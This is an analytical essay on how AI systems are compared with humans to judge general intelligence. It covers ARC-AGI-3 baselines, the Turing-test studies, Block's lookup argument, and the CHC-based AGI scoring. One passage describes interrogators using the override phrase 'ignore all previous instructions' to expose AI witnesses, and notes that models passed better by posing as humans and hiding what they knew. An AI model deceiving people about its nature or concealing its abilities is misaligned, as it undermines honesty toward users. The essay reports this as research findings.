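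| | Physics | Number theory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 95 | 30 | 20 | 48 |
| Number theorist | 40 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Translator | 15 | 10 | 95 | 40 |
| Composite of the three | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The machine loses to a human on every task, yet its average is far higher than that of any of the three people.

Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, but she was not a number theorist. Compared with a composite of the best physicist, the best number theorist and the best translator, she would fall well below human level, and so would everyone else who has ever lived. In a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors argue that general intelligence cannot require the ability to do every cognitive task, because no individual can, as Erika Johnson reports for the University of California. They are right,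 because if it did require the composite's abilities, no human would have general intelligence, and it could not be something that humans have and computers lack. This does not settle whether today's models have enough of these abilities to qualify.

Some definitions of AGI implicitly compare machines with a composite of many people. Demis Hassabis's standard includes the abilities of all the greatest scientists and artists, which no one person has had. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation. A lawyer at the 90th percentile is good but not a genius. However, hardly anyone is at that level in law, accountancy and software engineering at once, let alone in every desk job.

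The composite is the right standard for a different question, whether machines could replace everybody. An employer can hire both a lawyer and a programmer, and so doesn't mind that few lawyers can program. A machine that falls short of the composite therefore leaves some work that people do better, but it could still have a wider range of abilities than any one person.

Examiners can avoid composites by giving every task to the same people. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how models behave in games that mix cooperation with competition, has the same 50 people do all 24 tasks. Such data would let researchers count how many people do well at every task, which a comparison of generality needs. But collecting it is expensive, and very hard when the tasks take years to learn.

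### Conditions that change a human score

The same people can look much better or worse depending on how examiners test them, and practice alone can make a large difference. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) reports how accurately undergraduates made two-way judgements about test items. Before training, they scored 81% on the first 20 items. On a later test of 100 items they averaged 90%, or 92.5% without the one student who failed it. In the formal work that followed, they reached 96.7%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a majority vote and the last from comparing the students' answers with a corrected version of the same data. Still, a machine that scored 88% would beat the students before training but not after it.

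Examiners also have to decide which tools to allow. *AwarenessBench* (2026) let its participants, who were high-school students, PhD students and engineers, use pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, but no search engines or chatbots. The 424 participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. When a model matches the score of a group like that, the score may partly reflect the work of other models.

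Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want researchers to deliberately measure teams of people and machines. By convention, researchers call a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues think this steers companies towards replacing people. They may be right about the incentives, but a team's score can't show how much of the ability is the machine's, and they accept that testing a machine alone answers a different question.

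*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed criticism of how researchers measure people. It examines well-known tests of language understanding, including SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks. Machines had overtaken the human baseline on six of them. Those machines are long out of date, but most of the faults the paper found were in how researchers had measured the human baseline, and these could recur in any benchmark.

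One fault was that people and machines answered different sets of questions. The machines took the whole test, but the human score on most tasks came from only 100 questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, that was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading machines scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six percentage points either way, so this result does not show that the machine was better.

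Researchers also combined the human answers in different ways. For one task they averaged individual scores, but for most they took a majority vote, which can be far more accurate than any of the voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Pay varied from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some poor human scores. Sometimes the researchers gave no information about who the people were.

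Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A careful reader would lose a mark on this question, but a machine may not, because it can learn patterns in the training questions that happen to predict the official answer.

Better reporting would help readers notice such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and how much time they had. It also asks developers to report important differences between the human test and the machine's. A developer could meet the standard and still have a weak baseline, but outsiders would be able to tell that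 it was weak.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a baseline specifically for AGI. Examiners would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because real-world tasks depend on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through formal education. The people and the machine would get the same instructions, answer format, access to tools and any worked examples.

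Examiners would then work out what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each of the ten mental faculties in the framework. If the machine beats 620 people out of 1,000 at reasoning and 310 at attention, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning and the 31st for attention. Percentiles are more informative than a pass mark because readers who disagree about the right standard can all use the same results. They work less well near the top, because a random sample of 1,000 adults will contain few outstanding mathematicians, if any. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

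They describe a machine that scores below the median in even one faculty as having significant cognitive weaknesses, but most people would fail that test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Mental abilities are in fact positively correlated, and if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. The other ten in eleven people would have "significant cognitive weaknesses", which seems the wrong description of someone at the 45th percentile for attention. A machine that only matched the median in each faculty would still be well above the typical person as an all-rounder.

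Burnell and colleagues' standard of the 99th percentile in every faculty is far closer to the composite. Perhaps nobody meets it.

### How a 42% success rate became 100%

ARC Prize has published an unusual amount of data about the people it tested on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter. The benchmark has 135 small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486.

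The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. About ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans". Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, and players completed the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All 10 people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest.

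Both figures are correct. Suppose each player has a 42% chance of completing a game, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%, and the chance that exactly one succeeds is 10 × 0.42 × 0.58⁹, or 3.1%. In the remaining 96% of cases, at least two succeed and the game counts as solvable. Even a game that only one person in ten can complete has a 26% chance of passing this two-person rule. The organisers tested 414 candidate games to arrive at 135, removing or revising those that failed, so their selection method guaranteed the 100% figure.

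So the 100% combines different participants' results. Participants made about six recorded attempts each on average, and the study can't show whether any one person could complete all 135 games.

The 42% success rate is also an imperfect measure of ability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before their time ran out. Participants earned $5 for each success and had a fixed 90 minutes, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that some participants raced through the games in this way and that the organisers excluded their sessions. The organisers also counted only attempts of more than 30 actions. The early quitting probably lowered the success rate, while the exclusions and the choice of games raised it.

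Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, tested people on the same 25 public games under easier conditions. Their players had a tutorial on the controls, a practice game they had to complete before going on, and up to an hour for each game. Liu and colleagues were studying how people learn, and they analysed only the 144 successful runs, so we can't calculate a success rate from their data.

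The previous version of the benchmark had the same problem. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that the leaderboard listed people at 98% on the first version and 100% on the second, which made the second look slightly easier. But the 98% was the score of one person who attempted all 100 tasks, while the 100% meant that at least two people had solved some part of each task. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a task solved it, so the average person scored about 53% at most. The post also suggests that some tasks may have more than one reasonable answer, in which case even a perfect reasoner would sometimes miss the official one.

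### The median of those who finished

ARC-AGI-3 also compares how many actions people and machines need. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but found that this rewarded luck, because a player who happened to make the right early choice could set a standard that reasoning could not reliably match. The baseline is now the median player or, if the number of players is even, whichever of the middle two took more actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.

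Suppose ten people try a game and four complete the last level, in 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions. The old baseline would be 30 actions and the new one 50. A machine that needs 40 actions would be below human level under the old baseline and above it under the new one.

Neither version counts the six people who never completed the level. If they were ranked below the four who did, the median of all ten would be someone who failed, and a machine that finished in a thousand actions would beat that person. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player failed to reach the end. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* correctly defines the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, but its summary compares Astra with "the median tested human", who was often a weaker player.

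### What the average person would score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI's model had just scored 38.3%, so the company had an interest in a low human average, and the estimate is worth checking.

A player's score for a game depends on how many levels the player completes, with later levels counting for more, and it falls if the player uses more actions than the baseline. The published table lists the levels completed by the ten best players of each game. The other players must have completed between zero levels and the worst result listed (or, where all ten finished, one level short of the end). If every completed level earned full marks, the average over the 25 games would be between 58% and 64%. The actual average can't exceed this range,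 since players can't score more for a game than their completed levels are worth. Up to half of the people who complete a level use more actions than the median and lose marks. OpenAI's 48% would mean that completed levels earned about four-fifths of full marks on average, which is plausible. The forum user momom2 roughly estimated from the published graphs that the average human would score between 40% and 80%.

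The estimate applies only to the public games. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores, are harder for both people and machines, so the average person would probably score lower on them.

The comparison also depends on whether people and machines work under equal conditions. ARC Prize says that both received identical information, which seems right for the instructions. But OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. The human players faced no similar restrictions. Changing those two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In another test the machine had the advantage, because Astra could write and run its own programs while the human testers had no scratch pad. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential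 parity issue" when companies use different settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He finds this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, so it hardly mattered whether the human figure was 100% or 48%. By July the choice between them mattered a good deal, because a score of 38.3% was little more than a third of the official human level but four-fifths of the average tester's estimated score. In September Astra passed both the average tester and the median finisher, so the choice of people could change the verdict on this benchmark for only a few months.

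## What behaviour can prove

When a machine matches a well-chosen group of people on a test, the result directly shows only how the machine behaves. Whether the right behaviour is enough to make something intelligent is a much older question. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought behaviour should settle the question, and in 1950 he proposed what is still the best-known test of machine intelligence.

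### The imitation game

In the game Turing proposed, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is the person. Turing wanted the game to replace the question "can machines think?" He imagined interrogators asking about mathematics, chess and poetry, so the machine would have to cope with almost any subject people can discuss in writing.

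Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. People often treat this as the pass mark for his test, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a separate prediction. The confusion has led to false claims that machines have passed. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and its promoters announced that it had passed.

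Turing accepted that failing the imitation game proves little. A man pretending to be a machine would lose at once because his arithmetic is too slow, and a machine might think differently from a man and so be bad at imitating one. He claimed only that a machine's playing well is sufficient evidence that it thinks.

### Language models pass

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass in the three-party game. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test.

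The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human and gave a reason. Half of the rounds had eight messages or fewer.

Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. This persona had done best in an earlier trial of five prompts. The software delayed the machines' messages, as if someone were typing. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

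| How often interrogators took the machine for the human | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators judge it to be human at a rate not significantly below 50%. This standard is easier to meet in a small study. If interrogators caught a machine in 14 games out of 20, it would still pass by the usual 5% convention, because someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that their interrogators could catch a weak machine, and they could. GPT-4.5's result doesn't depend on the convention, since 73%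 is far above half.

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%, so GPT-4.5's 73% is in one way too high. Interrogators evidently noticed a difference between it and the human witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion, and reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that some would regularly beat others at this game.

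Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, GPT-5 scored 59% and Llama 56%, while ELIZA scored 17%. Llama had scored 65% with Prolific users in the shorter games. The players were different, but the drop suggests that extra time may help interrogators a little. Nobody has yet run the hour-long version that Jones and Bergen recommend.

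Other researchers have run easier or broader versions. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who were chatting with a bot recognised it 60% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) describes 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges. The tasks included conversation, picture captioning and word association.

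### What the interrogators went by

Few interrogators asked the questions Turing had in mind. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often mentioned the witness's writing style when explaining their verdicts. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine did better if it hid what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

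ELIZA's score supports him. The program looks for keywords and returns a stock reply. If a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" One version is two hundred lines long. GPT-4o can write programs and explain contracts, but without a persona it did only about as well as ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. A test that gives these two systems similar scores can't be a good measure of general intelligence.

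Jones and Bergen deny that superficial tricks explain the whole result, because to pass, a model has to seem more human than the real person beside it at least half the time. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 seems human. But nobody had coached the real people, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether those people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played a slangy 19-year-old.

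According to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers treat passing the Turing test as evidence of intelligence, because fluent, fitting text is no longer a rare sign of thought. The test could still be demanding with other interrogators. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying people for correct verdicts and letting them practise. Such an interrogator might spend an hour teaching both witnesses an invented card game and then play it with them.

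### A machine that looks up every reply

Better interrogators would be harder to fool, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect ones would not be enough to prove that a machine is intelligent. He first defined intelligence without reference to an interrogator, supposing that, at least in conversation, it is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

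People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a vast team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine stores this list and only looks up replies in it. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints the second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, it finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would chat well for an hour on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever thing it prints.

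He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as white against one and black against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he seems brilliant, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

The list would be far too long to build. Block estimated that English has 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gets 10^400 entries. Block replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. Anyone who says that intelligence is just the capacity for sensible replies has to accept that this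 machine would be intelligent if it existed.

I think this answer succeeds against the definition, but it doesn't stop behaviour from being evidence.

No such list could exist in our universe, so a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block warned, however, that a smaller list combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. A short chat with an undemanding interrogator is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a long and varied examination.

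A language model can't be Block's machine. One with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, too few to store even a one-bit reply to each of his 10^15 sensible sentences. A model might still depend heavily on stored fragments. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses whether training produces look-up tables, and points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A system that reliably answers such questions must use more than the table.

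The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Block thought that a mind could work differently from a human one. He imagined people meeting Martians, enjoying their films and publishing their research, and then finding that Martian psychology was quite different from ours. Denying the Martians' intelligence for that reason, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes one way of producing intelligent behaviour, and he admitted that he couldn't say much about what the acceptable ways have in common.

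### The case for today's models

What intelligence is and how to detect it are separate questions, as Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) argues. Block was writing about the first question. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the article that Catholic World Report was answering, is mostly about how to detect intelligence, and concludes that current language models have it.

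Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. They start from the clear cases that people have it and a pocket calculator does not, though nobody can say exactly where it begins. They then remove four requirements that people don't meet or that seem irrelevant. A general intelligence can make mistakes, as experts do in their own fields, and it need not master every task, which only a composite of many people could do. It also need not work as a human brain does or exceed human ability.

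Erika Johnson describes how Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues think that the best models reach the first two tiers, and that people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

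The last step is to infer intelligence from behaviour. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, observes that in practice everyone uses some form of Turing test on other people. When a colleague solves problems and follows jokes, we conclude that she is intelligent because that best explains her behaviour. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way.

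Chen and colleagues also answer several objections, with mixed success. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training text. Such a system should fail on new problems, which is hard to reconcile with gold medals at olympiads that set new problems every year. Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. They reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example that a dropped glass would survive landing on a pillow. But correct answers to such questions don't show that a system has a model of the world, because Block's machine could give them too.

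Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models have no bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking could barely move and was no less intelligent for it. The philosopher Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that Hawking still had a body and acted in the world. Hawking's case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing movement, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop it with no body at all. Daniel Story, another commenter there, pointed out that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias to count tasks that involve moving.

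On agency, they compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner finds this comparison inadequate, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. But if general intelligence means being able to learn widely, it is hard to see why it would require this. Someone who could learn anything on request, but never chose what to learn, would be odd but would still have very general intelligence.

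Their reply about slow learning is weaker. They say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed only a year. That is true, but François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and by that definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). This matters because a machine could have a fair amount of general intelligence and still fall short of the human level that AGI usually implies.

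### What the tiers measure

The tiers are ordered by difficulty, but general intelligence is about the range of tasks one can do. In people, solving hard problems is a fair sign of range, because those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and no teenager has read every olympiad problem ever published. An olympiad gold medallist will therefore probably learn physics or a new board game quickly. We can't safely infer the same about a machine, because it may have read all the past problems, and it may be excellent at algebra but hopeless at something easier.

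Machines also don't meet the tiers in order. GPT-4.5 knew more facts than any of the undergraduates who questioned it, yet without its persona it clearly failed to pass as one of them. A model can therefore miss the first tier while meeting much of the second, if the first tier means passing the Turing test. If it means only holding an adequate conversation, the Turing test results add little evidence that a model has met it.

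Maudlin's best point is that an inference to the best explanation should use everything that is known, including how the thing being judged came about. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop is full of skilful imitations. Engineers train language models to continue human text, so the models would produce human-sounding text whether or not they understood it.

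Some behaviours are stronger evidence of general intelligence than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a model a 20% chance of having general intelligence, which is odds of 1 to 4. A convincing chat is 90% likely if the model has it and 60% likely if the model is only a good mimic. The chat therefore multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the chance to 27%. Suppose instead that the model solves hard, new problems in several unrelated fields, which is 50% likely if it has general intelligence and 1% likely if it doesn't. That multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the chance from 20% to 93%.

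So behaviour can be strong evidence even about a machine built to imitate people, provided that imitation alone would probably not produce that behaviour. Most of the disagreement is about the 1%. Someone who suspects that the problems were not new, or were more alike than they seemed, will use a much higher number.

### Like outputs from unlike processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that companies train models on benchmarks or closely similar material. They also cite medical research in which models still answered correctly after the researchers had removed key information. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the scan has probably found some pattern in the questions. This is their strongest argument, because it gives a specific reason to think that a good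 score might not carry over to real patients.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded even with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident ratings.

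They conclude that behavioural similarity gives "no insight" into whether a system has abilities such as judgement and error correction, but their own examples suggest otherwise. The experimenters found the difference between people and models by watching how each behaved when the evidence ran out, and anyone who doubts a pigeon's understanding can give it a different task. Both examples are reasons to test behaviour more widely and under worse conditions. Block's Martians also show that a different process need not be inferior.

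Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations. They cite Legg and Hutter's formula as a leading statement of that meaning, but the formula depends only on the rewards an agent earns through its actions, so it is as behavioural as Turing's game. Mark Gubrud's original definition doesn't fit their account well either, since it was mostly about matching people. They are right that a high score on a fixed set of tests would not meet most of the older definitions. They also discount AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, but AI systems have since proved much more famous conjectures.

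### Whether a known mechanism explains intelligence away

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of word prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without invoking intelligence. No such alternative explanation exists for people. He says that establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

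If this argument worked, it would apply to people too. Brains consist of cells that send one another electrical and chemical signals, and neuroscientists don't yet understand how this produces thought. If they one day did, they could explain human behaviour without mentioning intelligence, and by Vannacci's reasoning people would have none. It would be more natural to say that the neuroscientists had discovered how intelligence works.

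Vannacci can reply that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, so people count as intelligent whatever neuroscientists find. But this gives people a special status, and the argument no longer rests on the mechanism being known. His standard would also be impossible for machines to meet, because every machine behaves as its mechanism makes it behave. He says that AGI is possible in principle, but by his standard no machine whose workings were fully known could qualify.

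The word "known" also covers very different amounts of knowledge. Engineers know how they trained the model and what arithmetic it performs, but they mostly don't know how that arithmetic lets it translate a poem or find a bug. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". It is true that a model predicts words, but that doesn't explain how it finds a bug. Similarly, saying that a chess program chooses moves that make it likelier to win doesn't explain why it gave up its queen.

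Vannacci is right that people and models are not in the same position, but the difference concerns evidence. Someone who knows how engineers train a model has a reason to discount its fluent conversation, but not a neighbour's.

### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers can sometimes find out how a trained network produces an answer by studying the activity inside it. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 correctly. It might have memorised the sum, or it might add 7 and 8, carry the 1 and continue. A researcher who suspects it is carrying can look for internal activity that appears whenever a sum involves carrying, then alter that activity while the model works. If the answer changes from 85 to 75, the model was using the carried digit, and it probably has a method that works for sums it has never seen.

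Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar with the board game Othello. They trained a small network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. At least for one small world, this answers the objection about world models better than Chen and colleagues' definition does, because it rules out the possibility that the network was only matching lists of moves. Oddly, the discovery counts against the network by Vannacci's standard, because it makes the mechanism better known.

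Evidence about how a model reaches its answers is most useful when two explanations fit the same behaviour. If researchers found that a model answers medical questions from the wording of the options, its high score would count for much less. If they found that a model uses the same method to solve problems about money, heat and traffic, that would be good evidence that its knowledge carries over from one field to another.

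Nobody has established which internal processes general intelligence requires. Block could say only that they must be rich enough. When a model uses an unfamiliar method, testing it on new problems is the way to find out whether the method is a good alternative to the human one or a shortcut that fails.

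## Scoring a machine across the range of human abilities

Anyone who accepts success on new and varied tasks as evidence still has to decide which tasks to set. Psychologists have spent more than a century classifying human mental abilities, so one approach is to test a machine on each ability they have identified. By this criterion, a machine has human-level general intelligence if it matches people in every main ability.

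### Ten abilities at 10% each

The most influential list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems from the knowledge that people build up over time. John Horn added further abilities, and John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of sets of test scores in a 1993 survey. The theory has three levels, with the g factor at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and working memory, and below those are dozens of narrow ones, such as repeating a list of digits in order.

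Psychologists identified the broad abilities by looking for tests whose scores correlate more closely than g alone would predict. For example, among people with the same level of g, those who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at imagining folded paper, so psychologists class both tests as visual processing. The list is therefore based on evidence about how people differ from one another.

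In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turn the theory into a score for machines. Their large group includes Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC, and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt the theory's broad abilities into a list of ten, leaving out physical skills, and make each worth 10% of the total.

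| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spotting letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
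| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile jagged, and think the inability to store new memories is perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

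### How examiners award the points

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give sample questions and often suggest a pass mark, but they don't provide a fixed benchmark. They let anyone test a model by hand and accept that different graders may give it different total scores.

In science, a model earns 1% for getting the top grade in one of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, and 2% for getting it in at least two. Examiners test induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, with Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern. They set the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. On each version, a model earns nothing below the 50th percentile of people, 1% between the 50th and the 90th, and 2% above that, so induction is worth 4% altogether. GPT-5 earned 2%.

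Pass marks can hide large improvements. A model gets 4% for not making up facts if it makes them up on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, and otherwise gets nothing. Cutting the rate from 60% to 6% would make the model far more useful but add no points. The 2% for visual reasoning requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of them tests clock reading, so a model that reads clocks badly gets none of the 2%, however well it does on the other four.

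To test memory storage, examiners show the model something new, such as a limerick or a 3,000-word story. They then give it the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences and question it in a new session, with external tools switched off. GPT-5 could repeat a limerick within one conversation but earned no points on this test.

Most well-educated adults would also score less than 100%. By definition, nine people in ten are below the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, and the mathematics includes multivariate calculus. One sample task is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree isn't enough. That standard is closer to a composite of many people than their definition suggests. Burnell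 and colleagues criticise existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, citing this score as an example, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

### What a 2026 model would score

Hendrycks and colleagues list totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. GPT-5 lost 43 points, none of them in mathematics, so a newer model could improve on its total only in other areas. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematical problems, but neither that result nor a proof of a famous conjecture would add to GPT-5's total.

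Better reasoning could add at most three points to GPT-5's score, two for induction and one for adapting when a rule changes without warning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might get some of these. The other 40 points that GPT-5 is missing are for memory storage (10), speed (7), working memory (6), memory retrieval (6), vision (6), hearing (4) and general knowledge (1). A model could therefore be far better than GPT-5 at research and programming and still have a similar total. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year.

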